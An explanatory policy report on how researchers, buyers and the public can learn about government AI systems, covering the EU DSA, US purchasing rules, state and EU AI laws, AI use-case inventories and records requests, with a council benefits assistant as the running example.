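*EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot subject to the DSA's strictest rules on 31 August 2026. The Commission designated it a very large search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of that function in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply.

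The new duties include annual independent audits and access for researchers. The company chooses its own auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. The Irish coordinator, not the company, decides which researchers get internal data.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover, because many conversations never involve a web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission has not decided. It also says that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. That conflicts with Weller's statement, twelve days later, that nobody had received approval. Perhaps AlgorithmWatch had applied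 and was waiting for a decision.

The right to public data may be less useful for studying chatbots than social networks, because a ChatGPT answer normally goes to one person, while many people can see a TikTok post. But if the Commission applied its reasoning about X to ChatGPT, OpenAI might have to let researchers send questions to the consumer app automatically, which its terms currently forbid. That would make studies such as Wang and colleagues' comparison of APIs and chat products easier to repeat.

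Internal data could reveal things that tests cannot. OpenAI's records might show how often people ask ChatGPT about benefits and what it tells them, or which model answered consumers on a particular day. A council's software supplier could use the record of models to check whether a published test involved the snapshot it rents. Chatbot conversations can be more intimate than social media posts, so a coordinator would have good reason to insist on a secure system and that names are removed first. Article 40 also covers only data, so it would not entitle the university to send its letters to anyone's AI system.

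Researchers' right to data from business versions is even less certain. OpenAI's published user count does not separate personal accounts from business ones, and the designation does not appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. ChatGPT Enterprise can also search the web, so a researcher could argue that its search function is part of the designated service. OpenAI could reply that it offers the product under separate contracts and that employers control the conversations. The question will remain open until a researcher requests such data and the Irish coordinator or the Commission responds.

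The benefits assistant would almost certainly fall outside Article 40, even if it ran on an OpenAI model. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and the assistant searches only the office's guidance. It also has far fewer than 45 million users. An English council's assistant would also be outside the law's territory, although researchers based in Britain can apply for data about risks in the EU.

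### Access through the customer

If its contracts allowed it, the council could give the university access without waiting for a developer's promise or a new law. It could set up test accounts for the researchers on the live assistant, or ask the software company for a separate copy containing only invented claimants. It could also add a contract clause allowing a named outside body to test the assistant and publish the results.

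Test accounts come closest to the system caseworkers use. But if the council switched off access to case files to protect claimants' privacy, the researchers would be testing a slightly different system.

A separate copy would avoid the privacy problem, but it might differ from the live assistant, either through carelessness or because the supplier wanted a good result. To check, caseworkers could put 100 of the invented letters used to test the copy through the live assistant, and the university could compare the two sets of answers statistically. Suppliers would also have to update the copy whenever they changed the live assistant.

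There seem to be few public examples of councils, hospitals or government departments giving outside researchers this kind of access, and few published contracts that guarantee it. The closest precedents are only partial, as neither involved testing an AI system that public officials were using. Rickman used care records from a London authority but ran them through his own copies of the models, not the authority's software. Longpre and colleagues describe how the University of Michigan controls researchers' access to some of Meta's social media data, which shows that a university can vet researchers.

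In the audit suggested in the previous section, the university chose the letters and the council could not remove an embarrassing result. A contract clause could guarantee both, but it would also need to settle several practical matters:

- The supplier allows at least 5,000 queries, enough to detect a two-point gap in fraud checks.
- The supplier has 30 days to point out errors and security flaws but, like the council, cannot block publication.
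- The supplier obtains any permission it needs from the developer and the cloud company, including permission to name the model.
- Nobody suspends the council's service because of the tests.

Getting the developer's permission is probably the hardest part. A small supplier has little power to renegotiate with a large developer, though it could choose a different model.

A supplier worried about its reputation may still want a veto, but the council would then make decisions about people's income with a product whose faults it could not discuss in public.

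### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What it can reveal | Main risks | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Faults in systems that researchers can already open | Attackers may pose as researchers | The developer, by not offering one |
| Article 40, public data | What a very large service shows the public | The company may supply incomplete data | The company, though the Commission can fine it |
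| Article 40, internal data | How people use a very large service and how the company runs it | Researchers may see intimate personal data | The national coordinator |
| Access through the customer | How one organisation's own system treats test cases | Case files may leak, or a test copy may differ from the live system | The customer, its supplier or the developer |

Researchers could answer the newspaper's question about the council's claimants only with access through the customer. This is also the easiest kind of access to refuse, because the council can ignore the university's email. A researcher refused by TikTok can complain to the Commission, but the university would have no comparable body to complain to.

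Results would also accumulate slowly, since each test would cover one organisation's settings. Councils that use the same product could reduce the work by sharing a test copy and separately checking the guidance documents each had added. They would also have more influence as a group, especially before they signed contracts, because a supplier that expects to sell to 20 councils has a reason to accept a testing clause. A council halfway through a three-year contract can do little except ask the supplier to add one.

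## What developers must disclose to buyers and regulators

The US federal government has far more power over a supplier than twenty councils that buy together. Since December 2025, it has required its agencies to ask for information about the language models they buy. California, New York and the European Union have instead passed laws that require developers to disclose information regardless of who their customers are.

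### What federal agencies must ask for

The main American purchasing rule is memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy for federal agencies. It carries out President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that agencies buy. To help agencies judge models by these principles, OMB tells them what information to request.

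Whenever an agency invites offers for a language model, it must ask the supplier for four items:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what the developer allows people to do with the model
- a model, system or data card
- guides and tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that breach the two principles.

Large developers usually publish the first three already, so an agency that collected only the minimum would know little more about the model than the public does. A system card describes the versions the developer tested, which may not include the one the agency is buying.

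An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it. The optional items include:

- system prompts, particularly instructions for questions on which reliable information is incomplete or open to interpretation
- the kinds of output that safety filters block
- the results of the supplier's bias tests, and how it ran them
- any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules
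- enterprise controls, such as tools for adding the agency's own instructions or filters
- any system prompts, fine-tuning or filters that a reseller has added.

These items cover most of the layers where a deployed system can differ from the consumer app. Details of the reseller's changes would be especially useful to an office like the benefits office, whose software company wrote the system prompt. But OMB wants optional requests to focus on matters directly relevant to the two principles, and its example of a bias test uses politically oriented topics. An agency that asked how a model treats disabled claimants could probably justify the question as one about accuracy, but a reluctant supplier might dispute that.

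OMB also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing suppliers to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Agencies lose little by this, since they can test for unfair treatment by asking the model enough questions. However, the memo doesn't include a substitute, such as a hash of the weights, that would let an agency confirm which snapshot of the model it was using.

The memo exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. An agency could therefore buy a model such as Claude Gov for a classified network without requesting even the four basic items, although separate defence and intelligence policies would apply. The memo will expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. If it expires, suppliers would still have to honour existing contracts that include its requirements, but agencies could leave those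 requirements out of new contracts.

### A standard contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy through. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for AI purchases. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contains the full text of the March version, and the law firm Venable summarised the June version in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

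| Duty | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Name the models | All AI systems used in the work, within 30 days of the contract award | All language models used or made available, and the companies behind them, by a date in the contract or within 120 days of starting work |
| Report how they are configured | Whether the supplier has adapted a system to comply with commercial rules or those of a non-US government, within 30 days of the award | Whether the supplier has adapted a model to comply with a non-US government's rules, normally within 30 days of the award |
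| Warn of planned material changes | 30 days ahead, for changes to the information above | 30 days ahead |

The June draft called for more names but allowed more time to provide them. Staff could have used an assistant for almost four months, and finished a three-month trial, before the contracting officer (the official responsible for the contract) learned which model it ran on.

The duty to report configurations would require a supplier to disclose that it had adapted a model to European law, but not that it had fine-tuned the model on old benefits decisions or told it to look for fraud. The March draft also did not require the exact model snapshot, so a supplier could arguably comply by giving only a product name.

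The March draft would have barred AI systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own discretionary policies, but it would not have required suppliers to retrain their models. A supplier could have complied by rewriting the system prompt or loosening the filters, which would have made public tests of refusals a poor guide to the government version. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects the draft to a dispute in which Anthropic objected to letting the military use its models for any lawful purpose. In June, GSA narrowed the government's licence to the work described in each contract and the features sold commercially.

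### The final clause

Comments closed on 3 August, and GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, effective 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the clause as a "class deviation", which means GSA treats it as policy until it withdraws the clause or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking. The rulemaking will include another round of public comments. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but do not have to.

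GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the final clause with the draft. Will's article on the changes mentions no changes to the duties to name models and give 30 days' notice, so those duties may well remain. The duty to name the companies behind each model has probably changed. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA deleted its definitions of developer, operator, integrator and service provider, the four roles that suppliers had to list under the June draft.

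The final clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, as long as government data goes into or comes out of the model. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally.

Agencies also gain a right to test the products they buy. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that the government can run its own automated tests on the deployed system, with its users' settings, rather than on a stand-in. The supplier must use its best efforts to provide the necessary tools. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a supplier that normally bans benchmarking could not use the ban to stop an agency's tests.

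Before replacing a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. An agency could use that time to send both models the same claimants' letters. It might get less time if it bought through a reseller, because the developer decides when to retire a model. In that case, the reseller must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the new model as soon as it is available.

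Suppliers must also report a material change that makes a model more biased or less truthful, or that weakens its safeguards. The seven-day deadline starts only when they identify the problem, so staff may already have used the worse version for weeks. A supplier that never tests for bias may never identify a change it would have to report.

If a system records the steps it took, the clause requires the supplier to give the agency a summary of them, including which model the system chose and which documents it retrieved. An agency could use this summary to find out that an assistant had relied on an outdated guidance note.

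When the contract ends, the supplier must delete government data and anything it built specially for the agency, including fine-tuned weights, unless the government tells it otherwise in writing. If a claimant appealed a year later, nobody could rerun the claimant's letter through the model that had assessed it unless the agency had arranged to keep a copy of the model.

### Who sees the information

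| Information | Who receives it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use policy, system card and user guides | The agency | Usually, because developers publish them |
| System prompts, filters, bias tests and a reseller's changes | The agency, if it asks and the supplier provides them | Only what the developer or agency chooses to publish |
| Names of the models | The contracting officer, under both drafts | Only if someone releases them |
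| Notice of a harmful change | The government | Only if someone releases it |
| Results of the agency's own tests | The agency, which may share them with the supplier | Only if the agency releases them |
| Record of the steps behind an answer | The agency | Unlikely, because it may contain personal information |

M-26-04 does not require agencies to publish anything they receive. The March draft of the clause barred the government from releasing a supplier's confidential documents unless a law specifically required it. Under the draft, the government also had no obligation to disclose its test questions or methods.

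Keeping the questions secret stops suppliers from preparing for them, but there is less reason to keep the results secret. For each type of name, an agency could publish the share of letters for which its assistant suggested a fraud check, without revealing any of the letters.

### How agencies buy AI in practice

These rules depend on officials knowing what to ask for. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. The report covers 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. It shows obstacles to making the new rules work, although all the contracts and agreements predate M-26-04 and the GSA clause, and GAO did not choose a representative sample.

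Agencies sometimes acquire AI without intending to. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GAO warns that such purchases may lack contract terms about AI, which increases the risk of unexpected costs and of a model becoming less reliable over time.

Officials who buy a product quickly can also lose the right to require tests of it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to buy an AI system that helps communities plan for natural disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long. The existing contract limited the AI terms the agency could add, so it could not make the supplier carry out further tests to improve the product.

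Officials on a Department of Veterans Affairs project to speed up benefits said that the department's standard contract language for AI was out of date. They had struggled to decide how to compare suppliers' offers because they lacked technical expertise. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed reported a shortage of experts and difficulty choosing tests. The shortage exposes a weakness in M-26-04's optional list, because an agency without a data scientist may not realise that it needs to see a reseller's system prompt.

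GAO found that the four agencies whose purchases it examined were not systematically collecting lessons that could help agencies avoid one another's mistakes. It recommended that each agency start doing so, and all four agreed.

Some defence purchases also avoid the ordinary purchasing regulations. In July 2025, the Department of Defense signed more flexible agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with four leading AI companies. GAO has previously found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

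### What suppliers object to

Companies that resell AI or build products on it say they cannot disclose what they do not know. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, described the problem in August in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Its members, most of whom use other companies' models, say that large developers will not negotiate their standard terms, do not sign statements of compliance for individual contracts, and do not usually tell customers whether they have adapted a model to foreign law.

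In M-26-04, OMB acknowledges this difficulty. It expects suppliers closer to the developer to have more information, and tells agencies to take this into account. GSA also softened the clause. The final version applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data, and requires "best efforts" in vetting them. The June draft would have required suppliers to report any known breach within 72 hours, but the final clause limits this to material breaches.

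Still, the Coalition accepts that a supplier can document its own work, including its prompts, retrieval system and sample outputs. If a software company can't obtain a developer's training records, that is no reason for it to withhold the system prompt it wrote.

The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the main developers and publish a list of those that had agreed. This seems sensible, because GSA has more influence over a large developer than a small reseller does. A reseller could then choose a model whose developer was on the list and had already promised to provide the information.

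Another objection was that the duty to name models "made available" might cover every AI tool in a large company, even those unrelated to the contract. The Coalition proposed limiting the duty to models used in the work. That would shorten the lists, but an agency would also want to know about a backup model its assistant could switch to but had not yet used.

Suppliers also raised the issue of trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft already exempted trade secrets from the duty to provide documents. An exemption is reasonable for training methods, but a supplier might also try to apply it to system prompts or unflattering test results.

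*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) describes the concerns of civil liberties groups. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said people could understand very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final clause a significant improvement, but said an official might still use it to pressure a supplier. If a supplier gave in by changing only the government version, outside researchers who tested the consumer app would see no difference.

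### California and New York

State laws apply to developers whether or not a purchasing official asks the right question. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state legislature amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

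| Law | What developers publish | What goes only to regulators or business customers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new or substantially modified model | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models |
| RAISE Act | A similar framework and similar reports | Reports of safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
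| EU duties on general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | Technical documents for regulators on request, and separate documents for companies that build on the model |

SB 53 could cover a customised version of a model, because a developer must publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. Making the model available to a single outside customer can count as deployment. The law does not define a substantial modification. A new system prompt would probably not qualify, since it leaves the model unchanged, but extensive further training might.

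Developers can also leave out information to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer could therefore have grounds to publish very little about a model it modified for an intelligence agency.

Both laws focus on catastrophic risks, which California defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could fully comply with the law without testing whether its model treats benefits claimants fairly.

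A customer who fine-tunes a model is unlikely to become a developer under SB 53. The law applies to someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the computing threshold, and a council's fine-tuning would use a tiny fraction of that computing power. The wording is not entirely clear, because the computing total includes later modifications as well as the original training. A company that heavily modified a very large open model would need legal advice.

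### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to disclose information since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

Companies that build products on a model have a right to documents that help them understand what it can and can't do. These include the model's intended tasks, release date and accepted uses, and the kinds of data used to train it. The software company behind the benefits assistant would be entitled to these documents, but an office that only used the finished assistant would not, and these provisions would not require the company to pass them on.

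The Act has no general requirement for a separate public report on each customised model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life cycle. The developer must keep its technical documents up to date, but the public may never learn that it made a special version for one customer.

If a customer does the further training, the guidelines give a numerical test. The customer takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. A rough estimate of the computing needed for training is:

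operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold for a customer would be a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the software company fine-tuned the model once on 50,000 benefits decisions of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

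The software company would not become the model's developer, even if training on those decisions had biased the model against people with foreign names. The test measures how much computing a customer used, but a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour considerably. A customer that crossed the threshold would generally have to document only its own modification, not the original training.

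The Act's rules on high-risk systems suit this problem better because they apply to finished products. They cover AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. A supplier must give its customers instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The benefits assistant would probably count as high-risk, unless the supplier could show that it only did minor preparatory work.

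A customer can also become legally responsible as the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of how much computing it used. This happens if the customer puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or adapts a general-purpose tool for a high-risk use. For example, an office that bought a workplace chatbot and set it up to assess benefits claims could take on duties that its supplier never had.

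These rules do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

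### Bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might be able to see customised versions that outsiders can't. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

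### The benefits office under these rules

American and EU purchasing rules don't apply to an English council. The council and the university can read the reports that developers publish under California's law. These might describe a model's dangerous capabilities, but not which snapshot the assistant uses or what is in its system prompt. The council would have to get that information through its own contract.

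If the office belonged to an American federal agency and had bought the assistant under the new GSA clause, it would be in a much stronger position. It could run the university's letters through the live assistant and compare a replacement model with the old one. The supplier should also tell it about a harmful change within a week of identifying it. The office could request the software company's system prompt under M-26-04, but someone there would have to think to ask for it.

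In an EU country, the office would have fewer rights until December 2027. After that, if the system counted as high-risk, the supplier would have to tell the office about the assistant's accuracy and known risks. The office would also have to tell claimants that it was using AI to help make decisions about them, and claimants could ask the office to explain the AI's role in a decision that seriously affected them.

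The university would learn much less than the office in each case. It could read the developer's system card and, in the EU, an entry in a public database of high-risk systems. But it would have no right to see the system prompt or the agency's test results, or to be told that the model had become more biased. If the American office ran the letters and found that claimants with foreign names were more likely to face a fraud check, the purchasing rules would allow it to tell only the supplier.

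The English council could copy the most useful American terms into its next contract, as Zava recommends to private buyers. It could ask for the system prompt, 30 days with any replacement model and notice of harmful changes. It would still need the previous section's clause on publishing results, because the American rules have no equivalent.

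## Public registers, records requests and state auditors

American agencies can learn much about the AI they buy, but the purchasing rules don't require them to disclose it to anyone else. The public has to rely on governments' registers of their AI systems, requests for official records, and state auditors, who can demand documents that an agency would not give a newspaper.

### The American inventory

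Most US federal agencies have to list their uses of AI once a year. An executive order introduced the requirement at the end of the first Trump administration, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The list for 2025 has 3,611 entries, up from 2,133 the year before. Part of the increase comes from NASA, which went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

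Each entry describes a use of AI, such as summarising patients' records, and not a model. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) sets out the fields. Agencies may have to give:

- the purpose, expected benefits and outputs
- the stage of development, and the date the system or pilot started
- the supplier's name, if there is one
- the data used to train or test the model
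- whether the system involves personal information, and which demographic variables it uses.

There is no field for the model's version, its system prompt, its settings or its safety filters.

Agencies labelled 445 entries as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Once such a use is fully deployed, the agency has to answer nine more questions, including whether it tested the system beforehand, whether anyone reviewed it independently and whether people can appeal. Most of these questions are multiple choice, so an agency can report that it tested a system without giving the results.

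The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic research. The register therefore won't help anyone who wants to know about Claude Gov or the Pentagon's custom ChatGPT. Agencies can also withhold all or part of an entry on the same grounds that let them refuse a records request, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

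### One entry

For 20 common office tasks, such as drafting documents or writing code, agencies can file a single line instead of a full entry. This example is shortened from the *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) of the US International Trade Commission (USITC), a federal agency that investigates imports.

| Task | Does the agency use AI for it? | Product | Licences or users |
|---|---|---|---|
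| Summarising long reports | Yes | M365 Copilot | 1 to 100 |

To repeat a test of this assistant, a researcher would still need to know:

- which developer's model Copilot was using, and which snapshot
- which settings the Commission's administrators had chosen, including the files Copilot could search
- the system prompt, with any instructions the Commission had added
- the date of the test.

The Commission last updated the list on 15 January 2026. Microsoft has since changed which models some Copilot customers can use, but the list entry would not show such a change.

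High-impact uses need a full entry, which is sometimes more helpful. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, lists two high-impact tools for processing benefits with "Microsoft / OpenAI" as the supplier. One is a policy assistant on trial, and the other, the Vocational Assessment Assistant Tool, is already in use. These are probably the nearest American equivalents of the benefits assistant. A researcher can tell whose models to test, but would have to guess which of OpenAI's many models the agency uses. For both tools, the agency answered that an appeal process was "Not Applicable", perhaps because claimants can already appeal against the decision itself.

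### What agencies leave blank

Those two entries are among the minority that name a supplier. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* reproduces the field from OMB's data file without correcting it. Agencies filled it in for 115 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 26%. At least 11 of those answers don't identify anyone. Four read "Law Enforcement Sensitive (LES)", four "AI Service Provider", two "Not available" and one "Vendor proprietary". Another gives the supplier as "Python", which is a programming language.

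The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, reported 215 high-impact uses, nearly half the total. It named a supplier for at most two of them. Some blanks may mean the department built the system itself, but a reader can't tell which.

The safeguard questions have similar gaps. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of the same file, found each question blank for about 71% of high-impact uses. Only 16 of the 445 entries report an established way to appeal. These figures exaggerate the problem, because agencies don't have to answer the questions until a system is fully deployed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted only deployed uses and found that more than 85% lacked some required information. That figure is a better measure of whether agencies were following the rules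 as of April.

Answers can also be too vague to be useful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text". Some agencies now publish less than they used to. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had explained in its 2024 inventory how it was protecting veterans from inappropriate uses, but gave less detail for 2025.

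### Who decides what is high-impact?

Each agency decides for itself whether an AI use is high-impact, and that decision determines how much it has to publish. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses and labelled two of them high-impact, while Veterans Affairs labelled 215 of its 367. Veterans Affairs treats patients directly, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

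The stricter rules now apply if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, whereas under President Biden they applied if AI controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies placed another 110 entries in a new category for uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that the agency decided were not.

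Agencies often argue that a tool isn't the principal basis for a decision because a person reviews its output. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls this a fallacy when the Department of Homeland Security makes the argument. Friedler thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be harder to evade, though it might also cover a program that only corrects the spelling in a decision letter.

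If a federal agency ran the benefits assistant, it could say that the caseworker makes every decision and the assistant only offers suggestions. That might be true in an office where caseworkers read each letter and often disagree with the assistant, but in a busier office they might accept nearly every suggestion. The agency could show which is happening by publishing how often caseworkers depart from the assistant's advice, but the inventory has no field for that.

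### The Homeland Security inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shows how much discretion these rules give agencies. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* divides DHS's 238 entries into 55 high-impact uses, 134 others, and 49 that DHS presumed were high-impact but then decided were not. The last group includes ELITE, which extracts people's addresses from records such as warrants and helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency, decide where to look for those people. DHS says officers check the addresses before acting.

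OMB told agencies to meet its minimum safeguards for high-impact uses by 3 April 2026 or stop using the systems. In July, DHS posted an updated inventory that filled in most of the missing answers. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS also removed some earlier answers. CBP downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its answers about safeguards. ICE changed its licence-plate reader from deployed to pilot, which exempts it from the minimum safeguards if the pilot is small and short enough, and deleted its answers about safeguards for that tool too.

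The same update showed that ICE had been using a translation tool, developed with Microsoft's Azure, since June 2025. In January 2026, the public inventory still listed the tool as not yet deployed. ICE uses it in immigration interviews, where a mistranslated answer could harm someone's case. For about a year, people outside the government could not have learned from the register that there was a tool in use to test.

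In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had not met even the minimal standards set by the Trump administration. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), they also argued that the inventory gives the public too little detail to assess the risks and effects of particular systems. That criticism can be true even though GAO, the federal auditor, reported in February that the January inventory contained the required information. GAO was checking whether the information was there, and an agency can answer every question without helping an outsider judge a system.

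ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by scanning their faces, supports the complaint about detail. FedScoop reported in January that the app was already in use but ICE had not finished assessing its impact. By June, ICE had answered the question about monitoring for harm with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but it gave no results or error rate. ICE also states that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app and refers readers to CBP, which operates them and lists the Japanese company NEC as the supplier.

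The department's own policy may weaken the safeguards further. Under OMB's rules, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum safeguard for a particular system, but must give written reasons, and the agency must publish a summary. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a policy DHS updated in October lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including those on prohibited uses.

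### Registers in other countries

Britain's register has fewer entries, but its template is better because it includes a field for the model's name and version. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with people directly. A department can still fill in the field loosely, for instance by giving a product's name.

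The standard is government policy, not law. It has been mandatory for central departments since 2024, and the government later extended it to some of the agencies they oversee. English councils may publish records but don't have to, so the benefits office could choose not to publish one for its assistant.

The European Union's database will have more legal force. The AI Act requires suppliers to register most high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets benefits, and public bodies must register their use of them. Entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section the public cannot see. Suppliers will have to give the system's name, its purpose and a short description of its data and how it works, but they will not have to name the underlying language model. Like the other high-risk rules, these duties will apply from December 2027.

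| Register | Legal force | Number of entries | Does it ask for the model version? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inventory | Law, with instructions from OMB | 3,611 for 2025 | No | Executive order in 2020, law in 2022 |
| UK standard | Government policy, mandatory for central departments | 33 by January 2025, more since | Yes | 2021, mandatory from 2024 |
| EU database | Law | No compulsory entries yet | Only for the system, not the model underneath | Duties from 2 December 2027 |

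Smaller governments have registers too. The Government of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service* leaves out systems still in planning and those that only follow fixed rules. Its English data file is 1.4 kilobytes, enough for a handful of short entries.

### Asking for the records

Someone who finds a vague entry in a register can ask the public body for the documents behind it. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request a federal agency's records, and Britain has a similar law that covers councils. The university could ask the benefits office for:

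- the contract, and any notices from the supplier about changes of model
- the results of tests the council ran before it accepted the assistant
- the system prompt and the guidance documents the assistant can search
- logs of the assistant's suggestions, without claimants' names.

It could not ask the council to run its letters through the assistant, because these laws cover information a public body already holds and do not oblige it to carry out new tests. The council could also refuse if finding the material would take more than 18 hours of work, so it is better to ask for one month's logs than three years'.

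The software company's system prompt could be the hardest item to get. The British law covers documents that a company holds on a council's behalf, but the company might say it holds the prompt for its own purposes. Even if the council has a copy, it can withhold trade secrets and material that would harm someone's commercial interests, unless the public interest in releasing it is greater. American agencies can similarly withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, as well as classified material and some law enforcement records. An agency can often release part of a document, and the Justice Department says it preferred partial release when deciding which sensitive details to leave out of its 2024 inventory.

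A records request can reveal how incomplete a public register is. Just Futures Law and two other immigrants' rights groups sued the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) under FOIA and obtained records. According to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026), the records show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when only 23 appeared in the public inventory. Some of the missing tools may have qualified for an exemption, but the DHS inspector general separately found 66 uses of AI that the department had left off its public list without a formal justification.

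The records also contained information that inventories don't cover. The immigration service uses a tool that flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny, and the records showed that it expanded the tool nationwide before approving the privacy assessment the law requires. Applicants don't learn that the tool has flagged them. The groups had to sue to find this out, and Just Futures Law is now pursuing another lawsuit over ELITE and a second ICE system, ImmigrationOS.

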